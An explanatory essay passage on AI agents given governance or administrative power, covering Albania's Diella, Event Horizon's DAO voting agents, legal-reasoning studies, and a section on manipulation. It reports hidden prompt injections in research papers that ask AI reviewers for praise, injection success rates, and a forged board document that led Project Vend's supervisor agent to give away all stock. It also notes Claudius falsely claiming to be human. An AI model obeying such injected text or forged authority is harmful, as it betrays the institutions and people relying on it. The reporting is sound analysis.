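Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella in September 2025 to fight corruption in public procurement, or government purchasing. In September 2026, ministers still described most of this work as a plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that month that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

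In November Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, his position is that technology supports every stage while people make the decisions. But he also said that Diella would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

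These statements are compatible if Diella scores the bids and an official awards the contract. Diella would then decide subject to sign-off, and its power would depend on how often officials disagreed with its scores. It would have less authority in the most concrete part of the plan, which is to collect information about each business from more than 40 public registers so that bidders no longer have to gather the paperwork.

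Rama also reported that procedures without competition had fallen from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the previous year. Diella could not have caused this drop, since work on the new system had not begun.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation concerns the agency, not anything Diella did, but it weakens the argument that software would take corrupt people out of procurement, because someone who maintains the system could favor a bidder by changing how it scores bids.

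### Unemployment claims, courts and arbitration

The Kansas Department of Labor may have given AI more administrative power than Albania has, though it has not appointed an AI minister. It replaced technology from the 1970s with an AI-enabled system that took 29 months to build. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which draws on a report in Route Fifty, the system transcribes calls and "auto-adjudicates" some cases, leaving staff to handle those that need human judgment.

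In auto-adjudication, software decides the case, so this part of the system probably belongs at the top of the scale. But the software could be a fixed program like Michigan's MiDAS rather than an AI agent. It also matters whether the software can refuse claims or only approve them, since a person wrongly refused may be unable to pay rent while waiting for an appeal.

The published results are about service. The old system was available only 65 percent of the time, and the new one runs around the clock. About 90 percent of people seeking help can now get it online, and training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. These changes help people who could not get through on the phone, but the results don't show how many decisions are correct. Michigan had also replaced an old system, and the new system's error rate became clear only when the agency rechecked its decisions.

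PYMNTS also lists permits, prescriptions and court cases among the work that states run through AI. A label like "court cases" could cover anything from transcribing a hearing to proposing a ruling, so we can't place a system on the scale from the label alone.

A clearer example comes from arbitration, in which two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued entirely in writing, so nobody has to judge a witness. The system assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Unlike people applying for unemployment benefits, both parties have chosen the process.

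It would be informative to know how often human arbitrators change the drafts, but the rate would be hard to interpret. If they almost never changed one, that could be because the drafts are excellent or because the arbitrators defer to them.

### Event Horizon's voting agents

The best-documented AI agents that both made decisions and carried them out voted in the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. They belonged to Event Horizon, a project that ran a shared pool of votes in that DAO.

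Event Horizon originally wanted more people to vote. In its proposal, it argued that someone with $500 of ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, had no reason to vote because their vote would have a negligible effect. It asked Arbitrum DAO to lend the votes of 7 million ARB from the treasury to a pool that small holders could join for free. A preliminary vote in April 2024 was 99.7 percent in favor, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool*, and the DAO delegated the votes for one year that September.

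All of the pool's votes went to whatever most participants chose. If ten people took part, each in effect directed 700,000 ARB, compared with 7,000 ARB each if 1,000 took part. Event Horizon expected low turnout to attract people, since it made each vote more powerful.

For the first six months, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. Event Horizon says it had estimated a few thousand, and the blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* gives the exact target as 2,625. The team talked to users and concluded that they wanted influence but didn't have time to read long forum arguments and join calls.

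Having so few voters also made the pool easy to capture. Someone created fake identities to swing a vote, apparently as a prank, when turnout was only about 30. The pool held the voting power of $3.5 million in tokens, at Event Horizon's own rate of about 50 cents per ARB, and the prankster did not have to buy any.

Event Horizon then moved all voting to AI agents, which worked as follows:

1. A user answered a few questions about their preferences, which took less than two minutes.
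2. The user's agent read each proposal and, in a later version, the forum discussion about it.
3. The agent chose how to vote and recorded its reasons. The user could see the choice in advance and overrule it.
4. Event Horizon counted the agents' votes and cast the pool's 7 million votes for the winning side.

A committee of people held the tokens and could veto the pool's decision, but nobody had to approve an agent's vote. If a user did nothing after the first two minutes, their agent would keep voting for them indefinitely.

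Participation rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. Event Horizon's voting records show eight or nine voters on some proposals and 90 to 96 votes on others, which roughly matches the blog post's figure of 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal.

### Is an accurate agent as good as a voter?

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing people with 95 percent accuracy would be better than ten people voting for themselves. This argument is serious because ten enthusiasts are unlikely to be typical of the token holders who don't vote, and a slightly inaccurate vote may represent an absent person better than no vote.

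However, the 95 percent was hypothetical, and the kind of error matters as much as the number. Suppose 70 people support a proposal and 80 oppose it. If their agents get 5 percent of each side wrong, the mistakes almost cancel out and the proposal still fails. But if the agents lean towards approval and wrongly vote yes for eight opponents, it passes by 78 to 72, although the agents are still right about 95 percent of the time. Agents built on the same model could easily share such a lean.

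Event Horizon described three polls of agents in which between 82 and 93 percent supported the proposal. This may be what the users wanted, since people in the DAO had approved the pool by an even larger margin. Checking would require asking a sample of users how they would have voted, and only then showing them their agents' choices. Event Horizon planned to follow up with users after votes. Otherwise, it assumed that people who kept using their agents were satisfied, which would include anyone who had forgotten about their agent.

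### The DAO takes most of the votes back

In May 2025 L2BEAT, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, asked the DAO to reconsider the pool, which was then the DAO's 19th largest voter. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called the move to agents a good approach but pointed out that the DAO had never approved it. It offered three options: leave the 7 million votes in place, cut them to 100,000, or end the program.

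Many objections in the proposal's forum thread were about consent. Delegates (people and organizations that vote on behalf of other holders) wrote that they had lent the votes to bring in more people, and that Event Horizon should have asked before using the votes for something else. One organization, SEEDGov, asked who controlled the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December. Event Horizon had tightened its identity checks and argued that each new agent made the pool harder to capture. That argument is true only if most of the existing agents belong to real people.

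One delegate initially wanted to keep all 7 million votes in the pool for a different reason. Arbitrum was having trouble reaching its quorum, and the pool was a reliable source of votes. On this argument, the agents were useful whichever way they voted, because they helped other people's proposals reach quorum. But relying on them for this would defeat much of the quorum's purpose, which is to show that enough holders care about a decision.

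The DAO chose to cut the amount to 100,000 ARB, and the committee began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the forum thread. Event Horizon had publicly supported the proposal, and its pool also backed it, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for no change, three for ending the program and one abstention. If those 218 participants shared the 100,000 ARB equally, each would direct about 459 ARB, valued at less than half of the $500 holding that Event Horizon had originally described as too small to be worth voting with.

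The blog post reports that the DAO later declined to renew the delegation, but it leaves out the more important decision in June, three months before the year was due to end. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows the pool still recording votes on an Arbitrum council election from 27 November to 3 December 2025.

The agents had real authority, but the DAO could revoke it without their cooperation or Event Horizon's. A draft agreement, L2BEAT's *[CANCELED] Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), provided for recall by a simple off-chain vote and left the tokens with the committee. BonkDAO's members had no similar way to recover their treasury after the attacker won the vote.

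### Plans and advertisements

NEAR, another blockchain, has a more ambitious plan. It would start with AI assistants that help people, then add AI delegates that vote for them, and eventually appoint an AI chief executive. On the scale, the agents would move from informing to deciding and executing. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that NEAR's new voting system, House of Stake, launched in late 2025. The launch is evidence that the voting system works, but the later stages need separate evidence, such as a record of votes cast by AI delegates.

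Many other projects also use the language of AI governance. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains and have a tradable token. Of these, 44 mentioned governance and an agent in the same sentence of their description. The researchers then read all 44:

| What the description meant | Projects |
|---|---|
| People who hold the token can vote | 23 |
| Rules restrict what the agents may do | 11 |
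| Agents take part in governance | 10 |

The ten projects' agents included a "CEO", a voting delegate and a group of debating "AI politicians". All ten projects advertised such agents, but a description is weaker evidence than a voting record and doesn't establish that the agents governed anything. The survey could also have missed agents in projects without a token.

Some projects promised agents that would check whether a DAO had carried out its decisions properly, or recommend better voting rules. Shen and colleagues found no project that reported using the checking agents in practice, and could not verify that any project had deployed agents to recommend voting rules. An agent with only the power to inform could have warned BonkDAO's members about the hidden transfer by comparing proposals with their attached transactions.

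### Who else can change the decision?

The people who operate an agent have power over its decisions too. Event Horizon told users that each was an "emperor" whose agent would carry out their wishes, but it could read every conversation and freeze groups of agents it found suspicious. It accepted that this made the pool more centralized and justified it by saying that access was "a free privilege and not a right". An unemployment office could not use that justification with someone who has a legal right to benefits.

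An agency that uses a company's model also depends on that company, which may retrain the model, add restrictions or replace it with a newer version. Any of these changes could affect how the agent handles borderline applications, even if the law and the agency's instructions stay the same. A new version may be better on average but still treat one group of applicants worse.

Appeals are more complicated when a supplier has withdrawn the model that refused a claim. A reviewer can still decide the claim afresh but may be unable to find out whether the same fault affected other people. In Arkansas, lawyers eventually found the errors in the home-care software because they could examine what the state had been using. An agency can reduce the risk of losing access to a model by insisting on a fixed version or running the model on its own computers, though it would then have to maintain the system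 and test replacements itself.

Suppliers can also go out of business. The company x23.ai, which provided AI summaries and other governance tools for 29 DAOs, shut down its service in September 2025. Tally, whose voting platform served Arbitrum and more than 500 other projects, shut down in March 2026, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. When a voting website closes, a DAO can usually keep voting through the contracts on its blockchain. But if a benefits office had handed its claims to a supplier's agent and the supplier closed, the office would need another system or enough trained staff to decide the claims.

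## Does an agent that can interpret rules avoid their rigidity?

An AI agent that can interpret rules avoids some of the rigidity of fixed code, mainly where a program applies a cruder test than the law it implements. It helps less where the law itself is harsh, because language models in experiments have followed legal rules more strictly than judges do. An institution can also remove this flexibility through the instructions it gives the agent or the software it connects the agent to.

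### The case for a decision-maker that can read

The student who fled home and sleeps on friends' sofas gets the lower grant only because the program compares registered addresses. An agent working from the statute itself could handle this case even if nobody had foreseen it. It could read the student's letter, recognize that someone in that position has no address to register, and ask for other evidence, such as a note from a social worker.

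Several earlier failures happened because software misapplied the written rule. Instagram's rules allowed the breast cancer post that its software removed. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS inferred intent from an unreturned form. A decision-maker that faithfully applied the written rules would have got both cases right without making an exception. An agent could also read an explanation from every applicant, whereas the Dutch grant office had a person look at an application only if the student objected.

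*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) summarizes the position of lawyers who think language models are already "good enough" to help judges interpret legal texts. US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. A conventional program could not have attempted the question unless someone had included trampolines in its rules.

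Nathan Schneider would use this ability to govern a whole online community. He objects that whoever runs a community's server holds the power in it, because nobody else can carry out a decision. At Social.coop, a cooperative social network, the technical team is supposed to implement what members decide, but sometimes does so slowly or not at all. Schneider used to think the remedy was a fixed program that held the administrator's powers and used them only when, for example, a vote passed.

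Under Schneider's new proposal, the members would give these powers to a "constitutional agent" and write it a constitution in plain language. The constitution could set some procedures exactly, such as the share of votes needed to amend it, and describe the community's values to guide the agent in other cases. The agent would carry out decisions through the platform's existing features. Members could still keep a deterministic check on the agent, such as a supermajority vote that overrides its decisions.

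Two developments changed his mind. Anthropic guides its Claude models with an essay of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands, and users of the agent program OpenClaw have let it run their computers from instructions in ordinary language. He calls the use of OpenClaw dangerous, and cites research by his colleagues suggesting that AI mostly shifts people's effort from running a community to managing its bots. He also worries that models carry biases from their training, but hopes a well-written constitution could compensate for them. Neither of his examples involves a community that governs itself through an agent, so that hope is still untested.

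### How strictly do language models follow the law?

Human judges apply the law less strictly than lawyers expect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether precedent (an earlier court ruling) supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers made the defendant seem sympathetic. Law professors predicted that precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's character.

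Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, as with law students. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed the law in more than 90 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for the students. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes attempts to make the model decide more like a judge, including asking it to predict how a panel would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

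Posner and Saran count this against the model, arguing that judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome and that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge because it decides like a student. But a defendant's likability is a poor reason to uphold or overturn a conviction. The Dutch official who thought a student with a car could pay for his own education was also using his discretion, and that student would have been better off with GPT-4o. The experiment shows that the model wasn't swayed by an irrelevant fact, not that it would fail to recognize an unusual case.

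Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly what happens when a rule and a fair result conflict. They collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict what judges would do made them somewhat more flexible, but they remained far more rigid than people.

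This result suggests that an agent would fix some kinds of rigidity but not others. The sofa student needs only a faithful reading of the statute, which a strict model could give. The Dutch parents with €500 of missing receipts would probably have fared no better, because an agent that followed the law as officials and courts then understood it would have sent the same €8,000 bill. An agent instructed to be fair might have ignored the requirement that parents pay a share of the costs.

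Companies have released much more capable models since these experiments. Greater capability alone might not change the result, because GPT-4o understood the sympathetic facts but gave them no weight. How much weight a model gives to fairness may depend more on how its developer trains it than on how well it reasons.

Strictness also has advantages. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a follow-up experiment on choice of law, where a court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences and found that every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. Comparing sentences with the average is a reasonable way to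 find erratic ones, but it would not reveal a mistake that most judges share.

### Do identical cases get identical answers?

The consistency in Posner's experiment may depend on having clear rules to apply. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three models on 500 harder cases, in which US appeals judges had split two to one. They summarized the facts and both sides' best arguments, then asked each model which side should win. They repeated each question 20 times in identical words, with the models' settings adjusted to make the output as predictable as possible.

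| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently on different runs. All three models were unstable on 24 of the questions, including two social security disputes.

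These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The cases were also unusually difficult, and most benefit claims would not divide a panel of judges. But an office would most want an agent's judgment in close cases, since a fixed program can handle the easy ones.

Suppose an agent approves a borderline claim in 70 percent of runs. If 1,000 people submitted that exact claim, the agent would refuse about 300 of them by chance alone. If the office ran every claim five times and took the majority answer, the number would fall to about 160. Human officials vary too, as the research on US disability examiners found.

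Testing only for accuracy can miss this problem. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) ran standard multiple-choice tests ten times and found that models with almost the same score differed greatly in how often they repeated an answer to the same question. It proposes making a model decline any question it can't answer consistently. In a benefits office, a person could then decide those claims. Checking for consistency would take more computing time, but it would direct staff to cases that are probably close calls.

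Two applicants in the same situation write different letters, with different details in a different order, so an agent that always gave the same answer to the same letter could still treat them differently.

### A small model reviews DAO proposals

Rizvi (2026), in *The Cognitive Penalty*, tested whether letting a model reason for longer makes its rulings better and steadier, using Qwen-3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on ordinary computers. Small models appeal to DAOs because each operator on a network can run a copy, so nobody has to rely on an AI company's servers.

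Rizvi had the model check 21 proposals against the constitution of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. Ten were real proposals that the community had passed. Another ten were copies of these that Rizvi had altered by adding a "sustainability clause", which let Optimism's foundation take tokens from anyone who had not voted for six months and so violated the constitution's protection of property. The last was a disputed plan to buy back tokens. The model reviewed each proposal 20 times with step-by-step reasoning off and 20 times with it on, for a total of 840 runs.

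| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine proposals correctly upheld | 100% | 75.5% |
| Altered proposals correctly rejected | 100% | 68.5% |
| Runs with no valid ruling | 0% | 26.7% |
| Average agreement between runs | 100% | 72.6% |
| Average time per run | 12.8 seconds | 226.4 seconds |

Rizvi concludes that immediate answers are better for this purpose. But nearly all the accuracy and agreement lost with reasoning on came from runs that ended without a usable answer, not from wrong rulings. On the genuine and altered proposals, the model reached a valid ruling in 291 of 400 runs with reasoning on. Of those rulings, 288 were correct, and the other three accepted the forbidden clause.

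Rizvi capped each output at 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some runs may have hit that limit. The cap is probably not the whole explanation, because the failed runs contained no more reasoning on average than the runs that correctly rejected a proposal. A missing ruling matters on a blockchain because operators commonly need two-thirds agreement before they can act.

The perfect score without reasoning is also less impressive because all ten altered proposals contained the same clause, which plainly broke a rule. The test therefore shows that a small model can reliably spot one obvious violation, which would be useful to a DAO whose members don't read proposals. It provides little evidence about whether the model could judge an ambiguous proposal or recognize a justified exception.

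### How rigidity can return

An agent may understand an unusual case and still have instructions that forbid an exception. Australia's government would still fear the cost of exceptions in aged care if an agent replaced the algorithm. The agent could read an assessor's note about the man with severely impaired sight and recognize that he needs more help. But if it were instructed to apply only the published criteria, he would stay at level 2. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model would follow such an instruction more strictly than most people would. Schneider's communities could face the same problem, because a platform might impose a "meta-constitution" that limits what each community can put in its constitution.

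A person who has to apply a bad rule can still object to it. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says she will hold her nose and follow the law even if that means setting a bad precedent. She may then say in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider its approach. An office could likewise tell its agent to report troubling results, even if it doesn't let the agent change them.

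The software around the agent can be just as restrictive. Suppose the grant office connects an agent to its old database, which accepts a registered address and calculates the grant from it. The agent might conclude from the student's letter that the higher grant is due but have no way to pay it. It could enter a friend's address as the student's own, but that would falsify the record and hide the exception from anyone checking the system. Australian officials had a similar problem with the unemployment payments that their computer kept canceling. Schneider's plan to have agents work through a platform's existing features would also limit them to what those features allow.

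Rigidity can also spread when many offices use the same model, even if each office allows exceptions. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is "reasonable" in law to 500 people and to 26 models, 20 times each. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, while the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but usually varied much less. For example, most models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a tenant's home.

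Some typical answers differed considerably:

| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long may the government detain an immigrant before removal? | 10 days | 90 days |
| How long may someone wait for a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| How long should a traffic stop last? | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| What share of profits should a carmaker spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |
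| How long may an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor? | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favour governments and companies. The models may instead have repeated rules they had learned. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and 24 hours is a common notice period in American tenancy law. That would explain some of the answers, but it would also mean that the models answered a question about what is reasonable with a number from a statute. The researchers had asked for a number with no reasoning, so an agent with a full case file might do better.

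The models' answers also resembled those of older, white, male and more educated participants slightly more than those of other people. An official with these leanings affects only one caseload, but if every benefits office in a country used the same model, a claimant could not get a different view by moving or by finding a more sympathetic official. Offices would also stop disagreeing with each other, which would remove a useful warning like the one Australia had when tribunal members disagreed about Robodebt's averaging.

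Using models from several companies would help, but perhaps not much. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, pairs of models agreed on 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. The researchers suggest that similar training may be responsible, or that their summaries may have favored one side. In Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a product manager at a legal software company argues that choosing a language model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". The people who choose the model in a public agency may buy on price and never think of themselves as deciding how to read the law.

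### What flexibility costs

A fixed rule lets people plan. A student who knows that the grant depends on a registered address can work out the amount before renting a room. If an agent will decide whether the student really lives away from home, the student has to sign the lease before knowing the amount. An agent that considers explanations can also act on a false one, or favor the applicant who writes the better letter.

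It is also harder to prove that an agent treated like cases alike. An auditor can enter two people's facts into a fixed program and see whether the results match. But an agent's decision may depend on anything in the file, including legally irrelevant details. Its written reasons may not settle the question, because nobody can be sure that they produced the decision, as Posner pointed out in his lecture. The same is true of people's reasons, as the judges who never mentioned the defendant's character showed.

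An auditor can test an agent in a way that would be impractical with an official, who would remember the file. The auditor can submit the same claim hundreds of times, change only the applicant's name or nationality in half of the copies, and compare the results. Reliably detecting the difference between a 30 percent and a 40 percent refusal rate takes about 350 runs of each version of the claim. The auditor needs the same model version, instructions and documents that the office used, so a claimant who has only a refusal letter cannot run the test.

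## Can an AI agent in office be manipulated or overwhelmed?

An AI agent in office can be manipulated, although the best models are much harder to trick than they were in 2025. People exploit a smart contract through what its code permits. They can exploit an AI agent the same way, because it acts through ordinary software, but they can also manipulate it through what they tell it. An office can't remove this second vulnerability, because the agent has to consider what applicants write to judge their applications.

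### Disguised instructions and ordinary persuasion

Prompt injection is text placed in an AI agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The text might be in an email, a web page or a document attached to a claim. A well-written conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data, so whatever an applicant types into the surname box is treated only as a surname. A language model receives the office's instructions and the applicant's letter as one stream of text, and has to infer from context which words are instructions it should follow.

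An applicant can openly try to persuade an AI agent by pleading hardship, claiming that someone senior has already agreed, or repeating the request. People do the same with human officials, and much of it is legitimate. A student sleeping on friends' sofas, for example, depends on a decision-maker that takes explanations seriously. An office therefore can't sensibly forbid its agent to be persuaded by what a document says, though it can forbid it to follow instructions in the document.

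Some academics have tried prompt injection on AI systems that might review their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI reviewer to give a positive review. One co-author defended this as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI. That defense would be stronger if the instructions had been to do something that exposed the reviewer, such as include an odd phrase, rather than to praise the paper.

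An editor who checked a suspiciously positive review against the paper would have seen nothing unusual on the page. An official who signs off on an agent's decisions could have the same problem unless the office shows them the text the agent received.

### How often prompt injection works

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. These results for Anthropic's Claude models come from its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and from tests by the security company Gray Swan:

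| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 using a browser, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| The same, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
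| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ too much to compare every row, but repeated attempts clearly raise the chance of success. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The observed rate was 63 percent, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds early. A public office usually has to let people apply again, so the figures for many attempts are more relevant to it.

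The agent's surroundings also make a large difference. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Other companies' models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did worse in late 2025, with attack success rates as high as 92 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Later comparisons are difficult because companies publish different information. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of input, according to VentureBeat.

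The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a big improvement, but the result would not be surprising even if about 2 percent of such attacks worked. At that rate, an office that received 10,000 malicious documents a year could make 200 wrong decisions. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

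### Project Vend

Nobody publishes a comparable score for persuasion, but Project Vend recorded months of attempts to persuade an AI agent. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

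Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for dangerous ones. But customers talked it into giving them many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After one employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal objects. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so it sold many of these objects below cost.

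An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and the metal cubes caused the steepest fall. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Claudius also made mistakes without pressure from customers. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Overnight on 31 March it began claiming to be human, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

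Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering, though a person still had to approve its purchases. One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic called this rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters". Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius made fewer promises it could not keep.

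Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions:

| Concession to customers | Change after the supervisor arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The supervisor may have replaced cheap concessions with expensive ones, since a refund gives up the whole price and a discount usually only part of it. It approved roughly 89 percent of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment and rejected the rest, more than 100. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the business began making money despite the supervisor.

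By the end of the second phase, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and the business had expanded to New York and London, but the agents were still easy to fool. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one option. In the confusion that followed, Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Both agents also approved a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and dropped it only when an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

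Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try. The supervisor, a second agent, gave them another agent to convince. They produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. The supervisor accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine gave away its entire inventory and went bankrupt.

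### From a fridge to a payroll

By June 2026 Andon Labs' agents were running shops and cafés, and at least one had become harder to deceive. About 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. This result looks better than the board document affair, but the two are not quite comparable, because Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, described the letter as an attempt to get illegal goods, which a model has more reason to refuse than free snacks.

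Vendo also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent in office should refuse such requests from strangers too, but it needs a reliable way to recognize the people who do have the authority to make them. The forged board document shows how hard that can be.

The later businesses have done poorly financially. In April 2026 an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had obtained permits and hired staff, but it had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that none of its dishes used. Andon Labs explained that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process at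 one time. Setup costs account for some of the spending, but business did not pick up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a shop named Andon Market. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing, customers and suppliers. The shop was losing money in September 2026. A month earlier, Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

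Many human managers would have dismissed the worker too, and probably sooner. Forgetting the policy is more worrying, because a benefits office that forgot its own rules would treat early and late applicants differently without anyone deciding to. The shop's workers have some protection because Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

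### When the other side has a better agent

Applicants may also send their own agents. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees without consulting them during the bargaining. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

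People with the weaker model did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales.

The result applies most directly to an office that buys goods or negotiates repayments, since eligibility for a benefit should not be negotiable. If an office used an old model to save money, companies with better ones could out-negotiate it for years without its officials or auditors noticing. Individuals negotiating a repayment plan could be at a disadvantage themselves, because the office may be able to afford a better agent than they can.

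### Too many requests

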